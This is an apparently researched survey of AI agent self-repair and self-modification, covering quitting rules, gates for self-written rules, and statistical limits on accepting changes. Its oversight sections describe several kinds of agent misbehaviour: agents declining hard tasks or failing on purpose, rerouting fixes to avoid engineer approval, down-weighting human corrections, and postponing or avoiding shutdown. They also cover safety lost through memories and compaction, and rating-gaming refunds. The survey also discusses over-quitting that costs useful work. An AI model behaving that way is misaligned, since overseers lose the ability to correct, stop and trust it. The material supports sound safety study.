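A stable plan is valuable when other people have arranged their work around it. If an engineer has booked Thursday to review the migration, a revised plan that keeps that date avoids another round of coordination. It also gives the owner fewer changes to check.

But a repaired plan can retain the mistake that caused the trouble. If the shop's agent built its whole schedule on the note about the old test folder, replacing one failed step would leave the other payment steps just as faulty. Repair therefore makes more sense when the fault affects a few steps, but if the diagnosis undermines an assumption behind most of them, it is better to make a new plan. The experiments used planners with exact descriptions of every action, so their results may not apply to plans that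 a language model writes in ordinary prose.

### Language models with permission to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether telling language models that they may quit makes them safer. They gave 12 models, counting one twice because it ran with and without reasoning, 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each request was harmless but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two.

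Every model worked under three sets of instructions. The basic version did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The strictest version listed situations in which the agent had to quit, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. It also told the agent not to quit if it could safely find out more first. A researcher who knew nothing about the test tasks wrote the safety rules.

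Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Simple permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The strict instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with simple permission recognized that the address was ambiguous but sent the money anyway, while the agent with strict instructions stopped and asked.

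The averages hide large differences between models. The table compares the basic instructions with the strict ones.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Share of tasks quit under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

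Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks and remained about as helpful, partly because it was not very helpful to begin with, since a score of 1 means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted. The scoring rules also give credit for explaining clearly what information is missing, so the helpfulness score doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completed.

The safety gain is partly built into the test, because an agent that quits before doing anything risky automatically gets a 3. The tasks were also designed to be risky, so the experiment does not show how often the strict instructions would make an agent abandon clear, safe work. A single model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools and gave both scores, so an error about how a real bank or lock would behave could affect both the simulated events and the scores. Bonagiri and colleagues note that the results may not apply outside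 this simulation.

The experiment also tested caution about unclear requests, whereas a degraded agent has to recognize that it can no longer carry out a clear one. The later study by Cheng and colleagues is closer to this situation because it removed tools that the tasks required. Agents often continued despite instructions to stop.

### Objections to letting agents quit

An agent with permission to quit may use it to avoid hard or unwelcome work. Suppose the shop's agent has a 95% chance of success on each of 60 easy tasks and a 50% chance on each of 40 hard ones. If it attempts them all, it can expect to succeed at 77%. If it declines the hard ones, its expected success rate rises to 95%, but the shop loses about 20 successes and has to arrange 40 handovers. The agent should have attempted the hard tasks, because a 50% chance is above the original 45% threshold. The owner can remove this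 incentive by judging the agent on every task it receives, including those it declines. The owner can also give a random sample of the declined tasks to a copy of the agent that isn't allowed to quit. If the agent estimated a 30% chance of success on these tasks and the copy succeeds at 80% of them, the agent is quitting too easily. An agent could also fail deliberately and claim it was unable to do the task, and the owner can't rule this out from the agent's own report or a record of its failures.

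Quitting halfway can also do more damage than finishing or never starting. If the agent stops a database migration in the middle, some orders may be in the old system and some in the new one. The decision rule allows for this because the handover cost *C* depends on when the agent stops. If *C* is 0.8 halfway through instead of 0.1, the threshold falls from 45% to 10%, so an agent with a 35% chance of success should finish the migration, even though that chance was too low to justify starting it. It is better to decide before any irreversible step, and to divide long jobs so that the agent can stop safely between the parts. An agent that has to stop elsewhere should normally restore a safe state first. However, if it has lost the ability needed for the cleanup, it should leave things as they are and warn the engineers immediately.

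Finally, the successor may have the same fault. If the agent passes its payment work to a copy that reads the same note, the copy also has a 35% chance of success, and the handover is worth −0.30 − 0.10 = −0.40, which is worse than keeping the task. The owner should choose a successor that differs in the suspected part, such as one with a different memory if the note may be wrong, and try it on a short test task first. A successor without the fault can still pick it up from the handover. The full log that Xu recommends would include the agent's statement that all payment tests passed, so the handover should distinguish what someone has checked from what the agent only believes.

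## Testing the repairs an agent proposes for itself

If the online shop's agent hands its payment work to an engineer, the outdated note stays in the agent's memory and will cause the same mistakes the next time it changes payment code. Correcting the note would remove the cause, but the repair could harm the agent's other work. Suppose the agent replaces the note with a rule to run every test before submitting any change. Its payment work improves, but the full set of tests takes three hours, so it now misses the deadline on small fixes that used to take ten minutes.

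*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that checks for such side effects. The agent writes its own repairs as plain-language rules, and a gate outside the agent controls which rules persist.

### From an alarm to a rule

The harness leaves the model's weights alone and works in four stages:

1. Detect: after every turn, a separate service scores the agent's progress and coherence from 0 to 1. If a score stalls or drops, the service also checks whether the agent's latest tool calls were correct.
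2. Notice: the harness writes its findings to a workspace outside the agent's context, where the agent can look them up. If the second check also finds a failure, the harness saves the session so that it can replay it later.
3. Heal: the agent reads the notice, inspects the flagged step and writes a rule, for example to check a file's path before deleting anything.
4. Validate: the gate tests the rule, then keeps it or retires it.

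The agent can add and retire rules, but it has no tool for editing the scoring service, the gate, the saved sessions or the record of past decisions. The gate can measure a rule only while the agent is using it, so a new rule takes effect immediately and a bad one can do damage during its trial.

For the first stage, the harness records each score's peak and counts the turns since the score last beat that peak by at least 0.02. It reports a stall if the count reaches ten while the peak is below 0.5, and a drop if the score falls more than 0.15 below the peak. Here is an invented series:

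| Turn | Score | Peak | Turns since a gain | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| 3–11 | 0.28 to 0.31 | 0.30 | 1 to 9 | |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10, then back to 0 | Stall |
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 2, then back to 0 | Drop |

A score of 0.31 doesn't count as a gain over a peak of 0.30 because the difference is too small. An agent that starts badly but keeps improving never triggers a stall alarm, and one that has reached 0.5 can stay there without triggering one. Unlike a CUSUM threshold, these settings have no known rate of false alarms, and Tayebati and colleagues did not test other values.

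The shop's outdated note would probably not trigger an alarm, because the tests in the old folder still pass. The harness can also use a direct check of outcomes, such as the engineers' verdicts, if the owner provides one.

### The admission test

To test a rule, the gate replays up to three saved failures of the kind that prompted it and up to two protected cases. A protected case is a saved session and its good scores. The harness saves a session only if something in it failed, so tasks that went entirely well never become protected cases.

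The gate compares each new score with the one recorded when the harness saved the session. It keeps the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- The score that the rule should improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failures.
- No score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

Suppose a rule raises the score for correct tool calls from 0.40 to 0.70 in a failed session but lowers task completion from 0.90 to 0.80 in a protected one. The gate retires the rule because of that drop, no matter how large the improvement in the failed session.

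An agent's results vary from run to run, so a difference of 0.05 can be due to chance. With four scores in each of five sessions, a rule must pass 20 comparisons. If chance alone lowered a score that much in 3% of comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, the gate would reject 46% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would lead to the same decision.

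Where replay is impossible, the gate monitors the next three sessions instead. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. If there are no earlier sessions for comparison, the gate uses a previous failure rate of 100%, which makes the test very easy to pass. For a failure that occurs in 30% of sessions, a rule that does nothing passes 97% of the time, because it is rejected only if the failure occurs in all three sessions. The monitored sessions also include no protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that the harness could not replay, all 70 proposed rules passed.

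### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness, which gave 16 pairs of results. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules based on a replay. Of these, 172 had not fixed the failure that prompted them. The other 211 had fixed it but damaged something that used to work, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have kept them. Another 420 rules passed a replay, which means about a third of the replayed rules that fixed their own failure also did detectable damage.

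Some of those 211 may be false alarms caused by chance, but the gate probably also missed real damage, since it checked at most two protected cases each time. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in the usual practice of keeping any edit that raises an overall score, because such edits can break tasks the agent had already solved. Its stricter gate lowered the rate of these regressions in 19 of 20 settings, in one case from 36.5% to 0%.

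Task completion was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. In the larger of those two comparisons, with 166 tasks, the average completion score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Many of the pairs share the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an improvement than 16 independent results would be. The experiment also does not show that the gate caused the improvement, because Tayebati and colleagues did not run the harness with the gate switched off. The agents might have done as well by keeping every rule they wrote. The harness also cost 72% more to run and made tasks take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

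In one run, rules that had each passed alone seem to have done harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on a set of app-based tasks, the harness's advantage fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other or crowded the context. A second check, which replays all saved sessions under the current rules, did not prevent the decline. It covers only those sessions and looks for drops of at least 0.05 in a single session, whereas this loss was small and spread over many tasks.

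The experiment assumes the agent is not trying to get around the gate. The scores measure reliability, so a rule that made the agent more willing to carry out dangerous requests could pass.

### How errors add up

Even a good gate will eventually accept a bad change if the agent proposes enough of them. Suppose each of *n* bad changes has a chance *α* of wrongly passing, and the tests are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

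1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the owner independently tests 20 changes that don't help, each at *α* = 5%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%. The owner can keep this chance to at most 5% by testing each change at 5%/20 = 0.25%.

A lower limit on the share of tasks that a change may break requires more tests. If a change breaks at least 1% of the tasks that the agent used to complete, the chance that *m* independent tests all miss the damage is at most 0.99<sup>*m*</sup>. This falls to 0.25% when *m* = ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 ≈ 597. The owner therefore needs about 600 tests without a new failure to show, at that 0.25% standard, that the change breaks less than 1% of those tasks.

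| Bad changes proposed | Chance that at least one passes at 5% each | Limit per change for a 5% total | Clean tests per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 459 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 597 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% | 757 |

The number of tests per change grows slowly, but even the first row requires far more than five replays. A change that breaks 1% of tasks would pass five independent tests 95% of the time. At the 0.25% limit, five clean tests can rule out only changes that break about 70% of tasks or more, since 0.3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0024. A few replays are useful for discarding bad proposals, but passing them is only weak evidence against rare damage.

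Dividing the 5% works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an agent whose later proposals depend on which earlier ones passed. If the owner doesn't know how many changes the agent will propose, change number *k* can have a limit of 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)). The limits are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5%.

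### The price of a strict gate

Showing that a change helps on average takes much less evidence than ruling out rare damage. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives the old and new versions of an agent the same tasks and ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail. The test starts a running total at 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old one does, and accepts the change if the total reaches 20. If the new version is no better, each multiplication leaves the total the same or lower on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5<sup>8</sup> ≈ 26. Limiting that chance to 0.25% means requiring a total of 400, which takes 15 wins in a row. But a change could win all 15 and still break 1% of the agent's tasks.

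The usual alternative is to keep any version that scores higher on a fixed set of questions. When ZayxShawn tried this with small models and no real improvement available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no benefit. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. With the stricter test, the agents accepted almost no changes.

A gate can also be too strict. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates on question answering and programming. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' method, which limits the chance of even one bad change, accepted only three changes in 60 runs of 30 rounds each. Gao and colleagues propose TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. With TRUST, an average of 2.78% of the accepted changes brought no improvement,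 compared with 45.59% when the agents kept whatever scored higher.

TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than this result. In the experiment, the guarantee allowed up to 30% of accepted changes to be bad, and counted a change as bad only if it lowered the average score by at least ten percentage points. Losses just under ten points could add up over many changes without violating the guarantee.

Despite the loose gate's error rate, its agents gained an average of 23.6 points over the six settings, against 24.8 with TRUST, because large improvements were available and outweighed the bad changes. But their scores dropped more along the way, by an average of 8.5 points in the worst setting. An owner who can easily undo a change may accept such setbacks for faster progress, but a bad change to payment code may charge customers before anyone undoes it.

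### The theory of reliable self-evolution

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when an improvement on failed tasks is large enough to justify the risk to the others. Let *Z* be the share of tasks that the agent fails and *L* the contribution that better results on those tasks make to its overall success rate. On the tasks that it used to complete, suppose the change raises or lowers the agent's chance of success by no more than *δ* on average. The worst case is that all of these differences are losses, so

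overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*δ*

Suppose the shop's agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a new note raises its chance of success on those by 30 percentage points. Then *L* = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If *δ* is 0.05, the worst possible loss on the other tasks is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the agent gains at least two percentage points overall. If *δ* is 0.10, the worst possible loss is 0.08, which is more than *L*, so the owner can't be sure of a gain.

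The owner has to estimate these quantities from a sample. Cai and colleagues therefore add a margin of error to each estimate and accept a change only if the gain is still positive in the worst case. They prove that the chance of accepting a change whose true gain is below the calculated minimum is at most a limit determined by the sample size. Over many changes, both the minimum gains and these limits add up. If the limits sum to 5%, then with at least 95% probability the final agent is better than the original by at least the sum of the minimum gains.

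The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The model's weights stay the same, and only the harness changes.
- The measure of success is fixed and has an upper and a lower limit.
- The mix of tasks stays the same and does not depend on the agent.
- The tasks that test a change are separate from those that prompted it.
- Both versions of the agent attempt the test tasks afresh.

The first assumption could easily fail for the shop because its provider may update the model, and the third could fail because customers may send different requests once the agent improves. The guarantee also applies only to an average. If refunds make up 1% of the work and a new note makes every refund fail, the average falls by at most one percentage point, and gains on other work can hide the drop.

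Further changes also become harder to accept as the agent improves. Suppose it already succeeds at 96% of its tasks. Fixing every failure would gain 0.04, but with *δ* = 0.05 the possible loss on the other tasks is 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, so this rule can never accept another change. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures a change's actual losses instead of assuming the largest possible loss. This rule can accept changes after the first no longer can, but improvements still become harder to confirm as the agent approaches perfect performance.

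Their experiment with data-science programming shows how much a lack of evidence can limit an agent. Of 288 proposals, tested on 48 tasks in each of four settings, only two passed. In later tests on other tasks, 26% to 39% of proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had produced them, though these estimates are very imprecise. At least one of the rejected changes was a real improvement.

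### Fresh tests and reused tests

All of these calculations become unreliable if the agent keeps trying changes on the same test tasks. Suppose the shop's agent tests 20 new versions of itself on the same 100 tasks, and every version, like the original, has an 80% chance of success on each task. If luck affects each version independently, the best one will typically score about 87. The owner would see a gain of seven points, but the chosen version would score about 80 on 100 new tasks.

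The agent can also fit its repairs to the test tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), agents revised their harnesses using 45 command-line tasks, and a separate set of 10 determined which version to keep. On 34 new tasks, the chosen versions were not significantly better than the original. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) reports that harnesses revised by the agent scored higher on the tests used for selection than on new ones, by 2.0 points when the agent received little feedback and by 3.2 when it received the most. Harnesses written by people showed no such gap.

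Replays in the self-healing harness are reused tests of this kind, because the agent writes its rule after inspecting a failure, and the gate may then test the rule on that same failure. Passing shows that the rule handles that failure, but passing on a new failure of the same kind would be better evidence.

Hiding the tests from the agent does not fully solve the problem. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, point out that later proposals still depend on which earlier ones passed, and that correcting for the number of comparisons does not remove this dependence. They test one proposal on fresh tasks in each of *T* rounds and accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds √(2 ln(*T*/*δ*)/*m*), where *m* is the number of tasks per round and *δ* is here the total chance of error. For 20 rounds and a 5% total chance of error, lowering this threshold to five percentage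 points takes about 4,800 fresh tasks per round.

Few owners have enough tasks to test every proposed change on fresh ones. TRUST reuses a pool of 200 tasks and discounts evidence from reused tasks, but the owner has to guess how large the discount should be. In one setting, 23% of accepted changes brought no improvement when there was no discount, and a large enough discount reduced that share to zero. Another option is to reserve fresh tasks for changes that have already passed a smaller test. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent's own small tests showed a gain one night, but a run on reserved tasks did not confirm it. This check required an extra run on 256 tasks each night.

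The shop could also run fewer tests by collecting 20 corrected notes and testing them as a single change. One decision at the 5% limit needs 299 clean tests, whereas 20 separate decisions at 0.25% need almost 12,000 in total. Testing the notes together would reveal some conflicts between them that separate tests miss. If the batch failed, the engineers would have to find the faulty note and use fresh tasks to test the corrected batch.

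## How self-reconfiguration can weaken human oversight

Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, correct it and stop it. A gate that checks only the quality of the agent's work can accept a change that weakens this ability. Suppose the online shop's agent finds that small bug fixes wait two days for an engineer's approval. It writes itself a rule to submit them as text changes, which go live without approval. The fixes are as good as before and arrive sooner, so the rule passes the gate, but the engineers no longer see the code. Oversight can also weaken as a side effect of learning, summarizing or handing over work.

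### Approval that goes out of date

An evaluation describes an agent as it was when tested. Suppose the engineers test the shop's agent in March and approve it for work on customer data. If it has rewritten 40 notes and added three tools by June, nobody has tested the version that now handles the data. Checking each change separately helps, but it can miss conflicts between changes. In the earlier run, rules that had each passed a check seemed to do harm together.

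Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent can also become less responsive to correction. They describe a system that learns from task rewards and human corrections, and can edit how much weight it gives each. If five edits each halve the weight on corrections, a correction has only about a thirty-second of its original effect. The system can still keep getting better at its tasks, so tests of its work would not reveal the change. They support this argument with a small artificial experiment, not with evidence from agents in use.

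### Safety that erodes as an agent learns

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behavior. The paper examines changes to four parts of an agent.

| Part | How it changed | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained on tasks it had generated itself | Safe responses to harmful requests | | Lower in every model |
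| Memory | Stored strategies from three rounds of bug fixing | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | Unsafe results in the second task | | 65.5% |
| Workflow | Went through 20 rounds of optimization on programming tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In the memory experiment, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-Coder-480B carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights stayed the same. In another quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded, and it refused the rest. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

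In the optimized workflow, which looked harmless, the model wrote three independent answers and a further step combined them into one. Shao and colleagues found that this step could favor a detailed harmful answer over a safer one. A rough calculation fits this explanation. If each answer is independently a refusal 36.3% of the time, all three are refusals only 0.363<sup>3</sup> ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%.

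The 65.5% figure for tools is an average over eight models, each tested on 25 pairs of tasks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients. There is no earlier figure to compare the 65.5% with, so it measures how often agents make such mistakes, not whether they became more likely to make them.

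The memory and workflow results each come from a single model, but a later study found a similar effect of memory in seven models. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks. They measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests with and without these memories. The memories raised the rate for every model on all three tests. On a web browsing test, for example, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

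A longer context could have caused this, so Zhao and colleagues also ran the agents with extra instructions of the same length instead of the memories. The rates on the browsing test stayed at 17% for Claude and 49% for DeepSeek. The researchers concluded that the content of the memories was responsible, because memories of completed tasks describe how to act but rarely when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made agents refuse more harmless requests.

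Some of the increase in unsafe behavior came from greater competence. In 39% of the household tasks where memories made Claude's behavior unsafe, the memories had mainly helped Claude format its output correctly. Claude had seemed safe on these tasks before because it could not carry out the request.

Harm can also pass from a malicious task to a harmless one. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, alternated malicious and harmless tasks and let agents save what they had learned as reusable procedures, called skills. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves it as the standard setup. When someone asks for the standard setup much later, the agent installs the script. Before the final, harmless tasks, Mao and colleagues erased everything except the saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and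 learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks. All of them used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results provide little evidence about differences between models.

Learning also made the agents complete more of the harmless tasks in 15 of the combinations and more of the malicious ones in 17. An owner who compared learning methods only by their usefulness would miss the increase in completed malicious tasks.

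### An agent that shapes its own score

A self-modifying agent can learn to raise its score without doing better work. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past ratings, and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A CUSUM chart based on customer ratings would not have raised an alarm, because each needless refund would have counted as a success.

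Beyond that single simulation, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which the agent's history made a bad action look successful. Leading models chose the bad action in more than 60% of these cases, but never without the history. Since the cases were designed to mislead, the 60% does not show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

An agent can influence its record, for example by declining hard tasks. If it can edit its own tests or logs, it could also tamper with them.

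### Rules lost in a summary

When an agent's context gets too long, the harness often replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may keep the state of the task but leave out a rule the agent was following. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with seven models and nine tasks. Each task gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule.

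| Condition | Share of runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule visible in the full context | 0% |
| Context compacted | 30% |
| No rule given | 47% |

The share of runs with violations after compaction ranged from zero with GLM-5.1 to 59% with DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek-V4 broke rules in only 37% of runs without one. But the difference is six runs out of 27, which could be chance.

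The evidence that the missing rule caused the violations is stronger. With GLM-5.1, a long context that included the rule led to no violations. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero.

Compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points for company rules and by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models learn many general norms in training, but a company's own rules may exist only in the context. An agent is therefore more likely to break the shop's refund limit after compaction than a ban on stealing passwords, and a safety test that covers only general norms would miss this problem.

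Chen used a tight word limit for the summaries and always followed compaction with a forbidden request, so 30% is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in normal use. When the limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. In a smaller test, compaction did not affect rules in the system message, which many harnesses do not compact.

This can happen to an agent that has no permission to modify itself. But an agent that shortens its context in response to its own mistakes, which is sometimes sensible, will face this risk more often.

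### Work that moves to a less supervised agent

Handing a task to another agent can weaken oversight even if neither agent changes. Suppose engineers must approve every database change by a shop's main agent, while a reporting agent may change its own tables freely. If the main agent's search tool breaks and it passes a database migration to the reporting agent, the migration may go through without the engineers' approval. A check that covers only self-modification would miss this handover. Engineers who later stop the main agent may not realize that another agent is continuing its work.

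Nobody seems to have measured how often agents move work in this way, but Chen's study shows how a handover can lose a rule. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% to 13% when it worked from GLM-5.1's summary. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. An agent that followed the rules in its own tests may break them after a handover because the handover left them out.

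### What a rollback leaves behind

The owner can try to undo a change that turns out to be harmful, but *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that this gets harder once the change has influenced other parts of the agent. The paper distinguishes five layers and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how easily people can see its state and reverse a change. The scores are illustrative, not measurements.

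| Layer | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of the model | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Later training in how to behave | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Written self-description | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Memory | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Changes to the weights during use | 0.15 | 0.10 |

An engineer can compare two versions of an agent's self-description line by line. Changes to its memory are harder to judge because the engineer can read an entry without knowing how much it will affect later decisions. If the agent's weights change, the engineer usually has to infer the effect from the agent's behavior.

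In a small experiment, Tallam replaced an agent's self-description, which favored careful reasoning, with one that favored quick, decisive answers. The agent then built up memories from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the quick, decisive style.

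| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The new description and memories had raised the score from 2.0 to 7.0, an increase of 5.0 points. After the restoration, the score was 5.4, still 3.4 points above the start, so 68% of the increase remained (3.4/5.0).

The experiment used five tasks, one family of models and a model as judge, so the 0.68 is not a general estimate. The memories also recorded that users wanted fast answers, and an agent that had never had the new description might have responded to those memories in the same way. The result still shows that restoring one file may not restore an agent's behavior. If the shop's agent copied its outdated test instructions into other notes, correcting the original note would not be enough.

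Tallam later ran a pilot with small models from two companies, measuring how much the meaning of their answers differed from the original ones. The share of the difference that remained was 0.78 for one model and 0.80 for the other. The memory in this pilot was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers that neither model had written, so it could not contain traces of the changed description. The remaining difference may therefore reflect the extra text rather than the changed description, and Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate these explanations.

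### Whether an agent would keep itself correctable

None of these examples requires an agent that wants to escape control. Another line of research asks what an agent with a fixed goal would do if it could rewrite itself. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it meets four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off.
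2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct and stop it when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

An agent that simply maximizes a goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Soares and colleagues analyze a proposal that removes this reason by compensating the agent for stopping. Let *U<sub>N</sub>* be the value of its normal work and *U<sub>S</sub>* the value of shutting down safely. If the agent takes action *a* and people then tell it to stop, it receives *U<sub>S</sub>* plus

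*f*(*a*) = E[*U<sub>N</sub>* | no stop signal, *a*] − E[*U<sub>S</sub>* | stop signal, *a*]

Here E is the expected, or average, value. The compensation makes stopping worth exactly as much to the agent as continuing, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the stop signal. But the compensation also makes the agent indifferent to losing its ability to stop. As an example with invented figures, suppose an agent can choose between two new versions of its harness.

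| | Version that can stop | Version that cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Value of normal work | 100 | 101 |
| Value after a stop signal, before compensation | 10 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 90 | 1,101 |
| Value after a stop signal, with compensation | 100 | 101 |

The second version is worth 101 whether or not people tell it to stop, so the agent chooses it for a gain of one point. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any value in its normal work to keep its shutdown behavior. The proof applies to this design and assumes that the agent maximizes expected value. It also assumes that the programmers can specify what a safe shutdown is worth, which Soares and colleagues describe as a hard problem.

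*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways an agent might judge a change to itself.

| Type of agent | How it judges a change | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have afterwards | It adopts a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | By its current goals, without considering how the change affects its later choices | It is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident |
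| Realistic | By its current goals, including the effect on its later choices | It makes only changes that do not harm its current goals |

A hedonistic chess program, designed only to register wins, would rewrite its goal so that every position counted as a win. A realistic program, designed to actually win games, would keep its goal because changing it would lead to fewer wins. But if the designers had given the realistic program the wrong goal, it would resist correction, because changing that goal would make the program less likely to achieve it.

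The analysis assumes that the agent can make any change at any time, knows what each change will do and chooses perfectly. A realistic agent therefore keeps itself correctable only if its current goals give it enough reason to. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a design in which deferring to people takes strict priority over the task, so no gain in task performance can outweigh it. Such results apply to agents with precisely specified goals, and developers cannot yet specify a language model's goals that precisely.

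Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these arguments show a serious danger. Staying switched on may help an agent with one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting people's wishes, and the arguments do not establish which would prevail. Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which three models avoided a shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. In a follow-up, other researchers eliminated this behavior in the models they tested by explaining how to comply. Thorstad mainly questions whether such evidence supports predictions of an existential catastrophe, a much stronger claim than that an agent might weaken its owner's control.

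Recent models usually stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into records of unfinished work and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

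Some models continued even after confirming that a request to stop was genuine, for instance to submit nearly finished work. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures followed such a confirmation. However, nearly a fifth of all failures in those sessions came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command to postpone stopping. When models had no way to check requests, failures became much more common in most cases. Claude Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%.

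These agents had not rewritten their own instructions or tools, so the tests don't show whether an agent would keep responding to stop requests in the same way as it modifies itself. Researchers could test this by repeating the requests after each accepted change.

### The cost of forbidding repairs

An owner could avoid some of these problems by forbidding all self-modification, but the agent might then keep working while impaired. Suppose the shop's agent makes one payment change a day and has discovered that its note about the tests is out of date. 30% of its payment changes fail with the old note, and 10% would fail with a corrected one. If the agent keeps working for the two weeks it takes an engineer to edit the note, the shop can expect 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 additional failures. Pausing the payment work would prevent these failures but delay the changes.

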